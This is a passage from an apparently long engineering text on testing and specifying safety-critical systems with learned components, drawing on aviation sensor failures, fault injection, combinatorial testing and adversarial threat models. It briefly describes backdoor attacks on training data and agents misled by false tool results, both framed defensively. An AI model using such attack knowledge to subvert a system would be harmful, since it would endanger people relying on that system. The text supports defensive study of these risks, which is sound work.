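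One check based on different physics did detect the problem. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and separately from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. The two estimates differed enough to trigger a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it.

A similar pair of failures six years later shows why the vote went wrong. On an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao in 2014, two sensors froze at almost the same angle eight minutes after take-off. According to the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, the flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. Suppose two sensors are stuck at an angle a, while the third correctly reads a + d:

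average = a + d/3

distance of each stuck sensor from the average = d/3

distance of the correct sensor from the average = 2d/3

The correct sensor's reading is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so the computers reject it first, as they did on the A321.

By then the aircraft was descending. The angle at which the stall protection activates falls as an aircraft flies faster, and that angle had dropped below the frozen reading. The computers therefore pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the commander stopped the descent by pulling hard on the stick. He had to keep pulling for most of the next hour. The crew tried switching off the channel for the third sensor, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then suggested from the readings that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. When the crew switched off channel 2, the protection disengaged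 and the aircraft flew normally.

Designers had planned for one sensor disagreeing with two good ones, but in both cases two sensors failed together with similar readings. Near Perpignan this disabled the protection when the crew needed it, and on the A321 the protection activated unnecessarily. A requirement that addressed only the loss of the protection would not have covered the A321 incident. The FAA later required airlines to install flight computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. After the A321 incident, it also ordered airlines to replace certain sensors.

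### Qantas Flight 72: one faulty unit, but repeated spikes

Voting also failed in an accident where only one channel was wrong. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, throwing people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, recorded at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

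One of the three units that supplied the aircraft's flight data began to send brief false values, or spikes, among correct ones. The unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, for example by labelling an altitude as an angle of attack. It sent the spikes as valid data, and none of its built-in tests could detect that kind of error.

The flight computers had a defence against spikes. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, but if either differed significantly from the other two sensors, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for an isolated spike, but the faulty unit sent spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so the next one arrived just as the computers stopped using the remembered value. The computers acted on that spike and pitched the aircraft down.

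The design could cope with one bad unit and with a single spike, but not with spikes at a particular spacing. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had not revealed this. The ATSB concluded that the designers had not fully considered frequent spikes.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm, although the probability rules did not require it to. The pitch-down was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, and the limit for a hazardous condition is one in ten million flight hours. The ATSB noted that the flaw was within the permitted range.

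### The Boeing 737 MAX: one false reading with many effects

The 737 MAX had a software function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. It took that angle from one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could activate it. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Java after its left sensor read about 21° too high. Engineers had fitted that sensor the day before to fix another fault.

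The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Because of this rating, Boeing did not have to carry out a fault tree analysis or a failure mode and effects analysis. KNKT argued that the latter could have identified MCAS's dependence on a single sensor.

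Boeing based the rating on several assumptions about the failure and the crew:

- Its pilots tested an unwanted movement of 0.6° in a simulator. The final design allowed up to 2.5° at low speed, which they did not test.
- The tests moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. On the real aircraft, the same reading also set off the stall warning and made the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's.
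- Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than one, because they expected pilots to cancel each movement with the trim controls.
- Following FAA guidance, they assumed that the crew would react within three seconds.

A false reading persisted, so MCAS activated repeatedly while the crew dealt with several misleading warnings. KNKT concluded that repeated activations without enough trim in response would have increased the crew's workload, and that Boeing should have reconsidered how serious the failure was. An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but it was not working, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

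Another crew had the same false readings on the previous flight, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and landed safely. But a design that relies on this response needs pilots to recognise the problem while they are also dealing with other warnings.

In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded, again after a false reading from one sensor. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's final report, which lists the single-sensor design among the contributing factors. The US NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and objected that the Ethiopian report had left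 out evidence of this.

Two very different causes, a misaligned replacement part and a bird strike, each led to a falsely high angle reading on one channel. Engineers who list only causes might include one and forget the other. If they also specify the false reading itself, they cover both causes and any others that produce it, including ones nobody has thought of.

| Case | What the designers had provided for | What occurred |
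|---|---|---|
| Perpignan, 2008 | One sensor differs from two good ones | Two sensors froze at similar angles, and the crew relied on the protection |
| Qantas Flight 72 | One unit sends an isolated spike | One unit sent spikes 1.2 seconds apart |
| 737 MAX | An unwanted activation that the crew quickly corrects | One lasting false reading caused repeated activations and other warnings |

### Giving a learned component false data on purpose

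None of the functions that failed on these aircraft depended on a learned component. Engineers could read the rule for rejecting a sensor and work out, at least afterwards, why it picked the wrong sensor. The delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector has no such rule. If its training examples always paired a camera image with matching lidar points, its specification does not cover cases where the two conflict. The detector might then list one person twice, place the person between the camera and lidar positions, or omit the person.

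Engineers can find out by *fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing faults into a system or a simulation of it and observing the effects. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, note that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both recommend it. For the delivery vehicle, travelling at 5 metres per second, the faults might include these:

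- *Bias.* A knock turns the lidar by 2°. A person 20 metres ahead then appears 70 centimetres to one side, which could be enough to move them out of the vehicle's path. At 5 metres the error is only 17 centimetres, but by then there is less room to stop.
- *Delay.* Lidar data arrives 0.4 seconds late. A person standing still appears 2 metres further away than they are.
- *Freezing.* The camera repeats an image of an empty street, and a child who steps off the kerb never appears in it.
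- *Miscalibration.* The lidar overstates every distance by 5 per cent, so a person at 20 metres appears at 21.

Engineers should run the same simulated drive with and without each fault, so that they can attribute any difference to the fault. They also need to measure the vehicle's behavior as well as the detector's accuracy. Missing a person in one image may do no harm if the detector finds them in the next, but ten misses in a row may leave no time to brake.

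The timing of fault injections can distort the result. Suppose a pedestrian is close enough to matter for only six seconds of a ten-minute simulated drive. If engineers inject brief faults at random moments, about 1 per cent of them will coincide with the pedestrian. If only 0.5 per cent of all injections led to a collision, that could mean half of the relevant ones did. A rate of hazardous outcomes means little unless the engineers also state when they injected the faults and how large they were.

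Farooqui and Sangchoolie acknowledge that testing every fault at every moment is impractical, so they propose first searching for the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, then injecting faults near it. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean choosing drives in which it only just stops in time. The researchers also tried to reduce the work by having software build a simplified model of a simulated driving system with faults. Even with only two cars on 750 metres of road, the models became so intricate that the process often did not finish.

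### False results from software tools

Language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides which other software to use, face the same problem with the results they receive. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a warehouse. If the stock database is down, the agent gets an error message and can try again or ask someone. If the database returns yesterday's figure in the usual format, the agent can't tell from the reply that the figure is wrong. Querying the database again doesn't help, because the answer will come from the same outdated copy.

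Stock data allows rough equivalents of the sensor checks. A negative stock level fails a range check. A second database allows a comparison, provided it is not a copy of the first. Yesterday's stock minus today's sales gives an independent estimate of today's stock, much as the fuel burned did for the Airbus's weight.

A useful test would run each task with the correct result, with an error message, and with a false result in the correct format. Good performance with error messages is weak evidence of good performance with false results, because an error message makes the fault explicit. Testers should also separate cases in which the agent could have found contradictory evidence from those in which it could not. In the latter cases, a better model would not have helped, and the remedy is a second source of data or a person's approval before any action that is hard to undo. This test covers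 accidental faults. Deliberate ones call for a threat model, because an attacker can tailor a false result to the agent.

### What input monitors miss

Developers often add an *out-of-distribution detector*, which scores how unlike the training data each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. It can help when a camera sends static or the vehicle enters a kind of place that was absent from training. Inputs that are wrong but plausible are harder to detect because they resemble the training data.

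There is a mathematical limit to what such a monitor can do. Let p(x) be the probability density of inputs when everything works, and q(x) the density when a certain fault is present. For any monitor that sees only x:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The right-hand side is 0 if the two kinds of input are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the camera freezes at a random moment. The frozen image is an ordinary image of a street, so p and q are the same and the limit is 0. Any monitor that examines one image at a time will therefore flag frozen images at the same rate as it wrongly flags live ones.

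A monitor can detect a frozen camera much more easily if it compares successive images. Electronic noise makes real images differ slightly even when nothing moves, so two identical images almost certainly mean a freeze. In this case engineers gain more by changing the monitor's input than by improving its scoring. They could also compare the images with wheel sensor readings, since the view should change while the vehicle is moving.

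A familiar input can also produce an error when the sensors have no fault. In the earlier example of two towns, the pedestrian detector missed 10 per cent of pedestrians in fog. If the training data included fog, an out-of-distribution detector may not flag foggy inputs, because its score measures how unusual an input is, not whether the pedestrian detector's answer is right.

Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but causes more false alarms. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 images means 36 alarms an hour. Engineers could require five alarms in a row before the vehicle stops, but detection would then take about half a second longer and miss shorter errors.

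Another approach is to run several neural networks and treat disagreement as a warning. This can reveal uncertainty in one network, but if all of them receive the same frozen image, they may all report with high confidence that the road is empty. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, by Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, describes a design that reduces this risk for a system that helps pilots find a runway in poor visibility. The new neural networks and the conventional vision system receive data from separate sensors of different types. A comparator checks the detected lights and markings against both the conventional system's output and stored information about the airport. Forsberg and colleagues argue that engineers have to choose safety monitors at the level of the whole system, because a developer who works only on the network cannot decide what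 independent information will be available to check it. The stored information can confirm where a runway light should be, but not whether a vehicle has stopped on the runway.

### Writing the requirement

A specification can describe a plausible wrong input by its size, its duration, the number of channels it affects and the time allowed to detect it. The learned component must tolerate any such error that the monitor does not catch. If a monitor does not flag lidar rotations below 1°, the detector must work with a rotation of just under 1° for as long as the vehicle is in use. Without a test at that rotation, the detector may fail because of an error too small for the monitor to flag.

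The time limit comes from the vehicle's movement. Suppose the delivery vehicle travels at 5 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and must stop for a person who first becomes visible 12 metres ahead:

stopping distance = 5² / (2 × 4) ≈ 3.1 metres

time before braking must start = (12 − 3.1) / 5 ≈ 1.8 seconds

If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the system has about 1.5 seconds to detect a false input that begins just as the person comes into view. A ten-second persistence limit like the one on the 737's alert would be too long here, because the vehicle would travel 50 metres in that time.

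The requirements might then look like this, with invented limits that engineers would have to justify by testing:

| Wrong input | Channels affected | The detector must tolerate | Beyond that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar rotated | Lidar only | Up to 1°, indefinitely | Order a stop within 1.5 seconds |
| Camera image frozen | Camera only | Up to 0.3 seconds, repeated at any interval | Order a stop within 1.5 seconds |
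| Lidar data late | Lidar only | Up to 0.1 seconds, indefinitely | Order a stop within 1.5 seconds |
| Both sensors' data late by the same amount | Camera and lidar | Up to 0.1 seconds, indefinitely | Order a stop within 1.5 seconds, without relying on a comparison of the two |

The words "repeated at any interval" would require testers to try the pattern that the Airbus A330's computers failed to handle. The last row covers two channels that are wrong in the same way, as the frozen sensors were near Perpignan. Engineers would need a third source of information, such as a separate clock, to meet that requirement. Each row also needs a permitted failure rate, and testers should concentrate on errors just below and just above each limit.

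## How many simultaneous degradations need to be tested?

Mud, low sun and late lidar data can all affect the delivery vehicle on the same trip, and twenty such conditions can combine in more than a million ways. *Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of a few conditions, usually two or three at a time, in a small number of tests. It can miss failures that occur only when more conditions are combined, so how well it works depends on how common those failures are.

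### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a table of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one row. When t is 2, testers call the method *pairwise testing*. Here is a pairwise array for four conditions that the delivery vehicle might meet:

| Test | Mud on lens | Low sun | Lidar data late | Pedestrian in dark clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
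| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four pairings of yes and no. Five tests therefore cover all 24 pairs of values, while testing every combination of all four values would take 16.

The reduction in tests is much larger for bigger systems. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. One published method covers all the pairs of settings in 180 tests, because each test includes 190 pairs, one for every two inputs. But the number of tests needed rises steeply with t. For the same device, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that covering every combination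 of four settings might take 20,000 tests.

If mud and low sun together always made the detector miss a pedestrian, tests 4 and 5 would both reveal it. But if the detector missed pedestrians only when all four conditions were present, all five tests could pass. If any of tests 2 to 5 failed, engineers would need further tests to find out which of its three conditions mattered.

### How many conditions trigger a software failure?

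In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying how many conditions it takes to trigger real software failures. For example, a failure that occurs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 requires two conditions.

Kuhn and Reilly read 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. The table shows the percentage of bugs that took no more than a given number of conditions to trigger.

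| Conditions needed | Browser | Server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 or fewer | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| 3 or fewer | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| 4 or fewer | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 5 or fewer | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% |

Other systems had a similar pattern. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that 67 per cent of failures in a NASA application needed only one condition, 93 per cent needed at most two and 98 per cent needed at most three. Among 109 medical device recalls, only three involved a failure that needed more than two conditions, and none needed more than four.

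NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. If no failure needs more than t conditions, then testing every combination of t values is in principle as good as testing everything. The 2004 paper adds that each input must have only a few possible values and that failures must not depend on complicated sequences of events. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more, so it is not enough for critical software.

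Bug reports cover only the bugs that somebody found, which may be the easier ones to trigger. The counts may be too high for the server, because some reports listed possibly irrelevant settings, and too low for the browser, because some reports named a function that may itself have set several conditions. For the medical devices, 233 of the 342 recalls contained too little information to count the conditions.

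Outside NIST, Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) got a much less encouraging result in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*. They took 37 programs from a train control system at Bombardier Transportation in Sweden, created 1,368 faulty versions, each with one small change, and measured how many of them covering arrays could detect.

| Combinations covered | Average share of faults detected | Average tests per program |
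|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.3% | 19.6 |
| All triples | 57.2% | 50.5 |
| All sets of four | 60.9% | 105.8 |

The differences in detection were not statistically significant. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults may involve more conditions than earlier studies indicated, but other explanations are possible. One kind of change replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". That fault shows only when an input equals the threshold, so tests without that value miss it no matter how many inputs they combine. The programs also contained timers, and the researchers think tests that accounted for timing might have done better. Some changes may have had no effect on the program's behaviour, yet the researchers had to count them as missed faults.

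Artificial faults are probably not the whole explanation. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies in which failures needed at most four to six conditions, including one that used artificial faults. The train result is therefore better evidence for choosing values and timings carefully than for combining more conditions. Timing also mattered on Qantas Flight 72, where the spikes caused harm because they came 1.2 seconds apart.

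### Does the pattern hold for learned components?

In a conventional program, a failure often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code. A neural network runs the same code for every input, and its output depends on a great many learned parameters at once. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) lists as an open question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors. The slides quote accounts of two accidents. One involved two factors, a white truck and a bright sky, against which a camera did not recognise the truck. The other involved three, with sensors missing street signs and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun. Both accidents are consistent with the pattern, but two anecdotes can't establish it.

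Larger combinations may cause failures that smaller ones don't, even without any special interaction between the conditions, because small losses add up. Suppose the pedestrian detector works as long as a person's contrast with the background stays above half its normal value, and that mud, low sun and fog each remove 20 percentage points. Contrast falls to 80 per cent with one condition, 60 per cent with two and 40 per cent with three, so the detector would pass every test with one or two conditions and fail with all three.

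Engineers who recorded only passes and failures would get no warning of this. If they measured contrast, or how often the detector found people in a large set of images, they could see performance getting worse and try to predict what a third condition would do.

### Predicting three perturbations from two

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, tested whether such predictions work. Their software, TestifAI, applies perturbations to a set of inputs and records the fraction that the model still gets right. They used five tasks:

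| Task | Model | Accuracy without perturbations | First three perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | Noise, brightness, JPEG compression |
| Objects in street scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | Shift, scale, contrast |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6% | Darkening, video transmission errors, blur |
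| Pairs of questions with the same meaning | RoBERTa | 91.2% | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions |

Each perturbation had six severity levels, from 0 (absent) to 5, so three perturbations gave 6³ = 216 combinations. One of these had no perturbation, 15 had one, 75 had two and 125 had three. Each combination counts as one test, which means running the model on the whole set of inputs.

If perturbations acted independently, nobody would need to run the larger combinations. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of images with one perturbation, 80 per cent with a second and 70 per cent with a third. Independence would predict these results:

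first two together: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

all three together: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

To check the assumption, engineers run the pairs and compare each result with its prediction. Arif and colleagues use a chi-squared test, which adds up the following quantity over all the combinations tested:

(observed − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted) / N)

N is the number of inputs. Suppose the first pair scores 0.66 on 1,000 images instead of the predicted 0.72. The test statistic is then 0.06² / (0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 18. If the prediction were right, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the engineers should conclude that the two perturbations are not independent.

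Multiplying accuracies counts the model's mistakes on clean inputs more than once. The street-scene model is right 82.2 per cent of the time on clean inputs. If three perturbations were too mild to change any of its answers, it would still score 82.2 per cent with all three, but the product would be 0.822³, or about 56 per cent. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each score by the clean accuracy, multiplying the results, and then multiplying by the clean accuracy once.

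Even then, independence between pairs doesn't guarantee independence among triples. Arif and colleagues consider it likely in realistic cases, but in Li's example of three safety layers, described earlier, every pair looks independent while all three together do not.

TestifAI's main method therefore does not assume independence. It runs the 91 tests with two perturbations or fewer and trains a *random forest*, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on the results. The forest estimates the model's accuracy from the severity levels alone. Arif and colleagues also ran all 216 tests to compare the predictions with the true results.

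More than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This overstates how well the method predicts results for new combinations, because it includes the 91 tests used to train the predictor. The researchers also compared average accuracy over twelve regions of the test space and reported an aggregate error of less than 7 per cent. The hardest region contained the 27 combinations in which all three perturbations had a severity of at least 3. None of these were in the training data, and the largest error there was 10.9 percentage points.

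The method reduced the number of model runs by at least 58 per cent. Stopping each test once its result had settled increased the reduction to between 62 and 83 per cent for four of the five tasks. With four perturbations, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations had two perturbations or fewer, and the average errors were comparable.

These are good results for exploring a model's weaknesses, but they fall well short of what a safety case needs. An error of 11 percentage points is larger than the whole 10 per cent miss rate that Pai allowed per image in the airport sign example. The direction of the errors also matters, because an optimistic prediction could lead engineers to skip a dangerous combination. The paper is inconsistent about direction, since it defines the error as predicted minus actual accuracy but then describes a positive error as an underestimate.

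### What an average can hide

TestifAI estimates average accuracy, which the National Academies warned can hide poor results in rare conditions. Even the score for a single combination is an average over many inputs, so it does not show how the model would perform on the worst image. An attacker would look for that image, and Arif and colleagues say their method does not apply to attacks computed from the model's internal gradients.

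Users also choose the perturbations, so if nobody includes a wet lens, the predictor can't reveal that the model fails with one. TestifAI needs meaningful discrete severity levels, and a coarse scale could skip the point at which a model starts to fail.

The predictor learns from single perturbations and pairs, so its predictions can be wrong when strong effects appear only with three or more. Adding a modest number of three-way results improved the four-way predictions, so Arif and colleagues advise testing some triples when engineers suspect such effects. The software does not yet identify those cases automatically.

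The order of the perturbations can also matter. Blurring an image and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then blurring it. If every order counted separately, the 216 combinations would become 916. For a real camera, the order is often physically fixed, because light passes through fog and then through mud on the lens before the sensor adds noise.

### Several sensors at once

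Each perturbation in the TestifAI experiments changed a single image or text. But the delivery vehicle has two sensors, and the most important question is whether one can make up for the other. Arif and colleagues point to KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, three ready-made collections of perturbations for testing 3D object detection. They note that such benchmarks usually treat a perturbation such as fog as a single unit, so users can't control how its parts combine.

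Tests of *sensor fusion*, the combining of data from several sensors, can miss combinations of failures if they always degrade the sensors equally. Suppose a benchmark applies five levels of fog to the camera and lidar together. With five levels of degradation for each sensor, there are 25 possible pairs, and the benchmark covers only the five in which the levels match. It leaves out a badly degraded lidar with a nearly clear camera, which might happen if ice formed on the lidar's window. Engineers need the matched levels because fog affects both sensors, and the unmatched ones because each sensor can also fail separately.

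They could apply TestifAI's approach with two perturbations for the camera and two for the lidar. Of the 150 two-way tests, 100 would affect both sensors and provide the evidence needed for the AND gate in the vehicle's fault tree.

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, test the whole vehicle in simulation, with models of its camera, lidar and radar. They use covering arrays for settings with discrete values, such as the model of another car, and search for scenarios that violate a stated requirement. One requirement is that the vehicle must correctly classify an object within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. They can also search for cases in which a sensor failure leads to a collision. Checking for collisions matters because a vehicle can tolerate many brief errors, so a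 drop in the detector's accuracy alone does not show how much danger there is.

### Combinations that are missing from the training data

Engineers can also look for dangerous combinations without running the model. *Combinatorial coverage* is the proportion of possible combinations that appear at least once in a set of data. Kuhn gives an example with four yes-or-no factors and four records, written here with 1 for yes:

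| Record | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The records contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs, or 79 per cent. Two of the missing pairs are those in which b and c differ. If b stood for rain and c for darkness, the data would include no rain by day and no dry nights. A model trained on these records could not learn the effects of rain and darkness separately.

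Comparing two data sets can be more useful than comparing one with every possible combination. The *set difference* is the share of combinations in the new data that never occur in the training data. Kuhn describes a model that looks for aircraft in satellite images of California. When trained on 21,151 images from the south of the state, it did worse on images from the north, but when trained on 10,849 northern images, it did not do worse on southern ones. About 12 per cent of the pairs of features in the northern images were missing from the southern images, while only 2 per cent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. The northern set therefore covered more of the other region's pairs, despite being smaller. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in performance, though it comes from only one pair of data sets.

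In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on handwritten digits, training a network on upright digits and testing it on rotated ones. They then separated the images containing at least one pair of features that had not occurred in training from the rest.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs in training data | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
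|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |

Images with new pairs were clearly harder. But the accuracy of 49 per cent at 45° shows that an image can be hard even when none of its pairs is new. The result also depended on the choice of features. When Cody and colleagues left out the one feature that changed with rotation, coverage had no correlation with error. Similarly, engineers who record the weather but not the height of the sun could get a reassuring coverage figure from data that include no images taken in low sun.

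The link between coverage and errors also varies between data sets. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) tried to strengthen it on six data sets by transforming the features to move different classes further apart. The best transformation helped in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant difference in five and made things worse in three.

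Coverage measures whether a combination is present, not how often it appears. A single picture of a child in fog covers that pair, though a model would probably need many more to learn from. A gap in coverage is therefore a good reason to collect data or run a test, but coverage is weak evidence that the detector can handle a combination.

Collecting only the missing combinations may not work either. Cody and colleagues gave their network extra training on only images with new pairs, and its accuracy on the rotated digits did not improve. They suggest that these images may be edge cases that help little with typical ones.

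### Impossible and unanswerable combinations

Some combinations can't occur. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (Sanchez, 2016) gives the example of Internet Explorer on Linux. Testing tools such as NIST's ACTS let users list forbidden combinations before the software builds the array of tests.

Deleting impossible tests from a finished array can leave possible pairs untested. Suppose engineers replace dark clothing with night in the five-test array above. Low sun and night can't occur together, so tests 2 and 4 are impossible. Deleting them would also remove the only tests of six pairs that can occur, such as mud on the lens with lidar data arriving on time. The engineers need to build a new array that never combines low sun with night.

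Engineers should also be careful not to classify rare combinations as impossible. Rain and low sun, which might seem mutually exclusive, occur together whenever a shower passes on a bright evening. A rare combination belongs under a probability rule, with an estimate of how often it occurs, rather than on the forbidden list.

Some combinations are possible but destroy the information needed for a correct answer. If an image is so dark and blurred that it no longer shows a pedestrian, missing the pedestrian is not evidence of a weakness in the detector. Arif and colleagues screened for such images with the *kernel inception distance*, which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals. For one task, scores up to about 0.06 seemed generally acceptable.

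Counting perturbations or adding up their severities would have been a poor substitute for the distance measure. In one example, four perturbations with severities of 1, 1, 3 and 5 scored 0.043 on that measure, while three perturbations with the same total severity scored 0.088. The measure is also fallible, because some images with equal scores were recognisable and others were not. Engineers should have people look at a sample of the images from borderline combinations.

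For the delivery vehicle, they would have to check both sensors. A black camera image is still a fair test if the lidar data show the pedestrian, because the detector is supposed to work from either sensor alone.

If neither sensor's data contains the answer, engineers should usually keep the test and change the behaviour they require. Thick fog can hide a child from both sensors on a real street. Engineers can't reasonably require the detector to find the child, but they can require the vehicle to detect that visibility is too low and stop. Discarding these cases as invalid would remove some of the most dangerous conditions from the specification.

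### Choosing which triples to run

Twenty conditions at five severity levels give 100 single tests, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. Engineers could probably run all the singles and pairs in simulation. They could then use a predictor like TestifAI's to rank the triples and run those with the lowest predicted accuracy.

The engineers should also test some triples at random, because the predictor may be wrong about the ones it ranks as safe. If 59 randomly chosen triples all give acceptable results, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all triples are unacceptable. That could still leave up to about 7,000 unacceptable triples, so they still need to decide which combinations matter.

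Conditions that share a cause need to be tested together, however many there are. A winter storm can bring darkness, snow, road spray and a dirty lens within minutes. That combination of four is more likely to occur than many pairs of conditions, but a limit of two or three conditions per test would exclude it.

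## How do adversarial threat models set the boundary?

An attacker can combine several harmful conditions on purpose and keep trying combinations until one works. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model rather than from how often each combination occurs. The threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and researchers require the system to withstand everything that attacker could try.

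### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard vocabulary for threat models, sorts the goals of attacks on classifiers and detectors into three groups. An attacker who slows down the delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector until its lists arrive too late attacks its *availability*. One who makes it leave out a pedestrian attacks its *integrity*, and one who recovers its training images attacks *privacy*.

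An attacker's capabilities depend on access. Some attackers can change the training data and perhaps its labels. Others can change the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. The weakest may only be able to send the model queries and see its answers.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* (everything about the model) to *black-box* (little or nothing about how it works). Few real attackers know everything, but testers assume they do to see how a system would fare against the worst possible opponent. Keeping the model secret is also weak protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and an attack built on a substitute model often works on the original.

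A *backdoor* attack is itself a failure combination. Someone tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a chosen pattern appears in its input. The harm requires both the tampering and the pattern, so a fault tree would put them under an AND gate. The tampering is also a latent failure, because ordinary test images don't contain the pattern that would reveal it.

A threat model for the delivery vehicle might describe an attacker who knows the detector's full design, wants it to miss a pedestrian, and can reach the outside of the vehicle for a few minutes but can't alter the software or training data. This excludes a dishonest supplier of training images, and engineers need to state that exclusion because protection against one threat may not carry over to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that training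 a classifier to withstand altered inputs may do nothing to detect a backdoor.

The NIST vocabulary helps engineers describe the boundary but not decide where to set it. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

### Why small probabilities no longer justify leaving a combination out

Reliability engineers estimate a detector's failure probability from the images that arrive in ordinary use. An attacker changes which images arrive. Suppose an odd arrangement of light and shapes makes the detector miss a person. If the arrangement occurs naturally once in ten million images, it hardly affects the failure rate. But someone who discovers it can recreate it at will, and a close enough copy will cause the same failure in every vehicle that carries the same model.

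Engineers can't find the probability of two faults occurring together by multiplying their separate probabilities when one attacker can cause both, as when a vandal covers the camera lens and the lidar window. To add vandalism to the fault tree as a common cause, they would need to know how often it happens, which they seldom do. The rate would also change, because people copy attacks that work and abandon those that don't.

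Adversarial threat models use an attacker's costs, access and motive instead of failure rates. These are much less effective at ruling out combinations, because costs add up while independent probabilities multiply. Two independent faults that each have a probability of one in 1,000 have a joint probability of one in a million. Two steps that each cost an attacker €100 cost €200 together, or less if the attacker can do both in one visit to the vehicle. The attacker can also wait for conditions such as low sun at no extra cost.

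The access an attack requires is a better reason to exclude a combination than the attacker's motive. Covering two sensors on the same vehicle takes the same kind of access as covering one, so a requirement that included one covered sensor but not both would be hard to defend. Excluding a backdoor attack is easier to justify, because the attacker needs access to both the training data and the street where the trigger is placed. An attacker has little motive to use an elaborate attack if a simpler one would achieve the same thing, but this is a reason to exclude the elaborate attack only until the designers block the simpler one.

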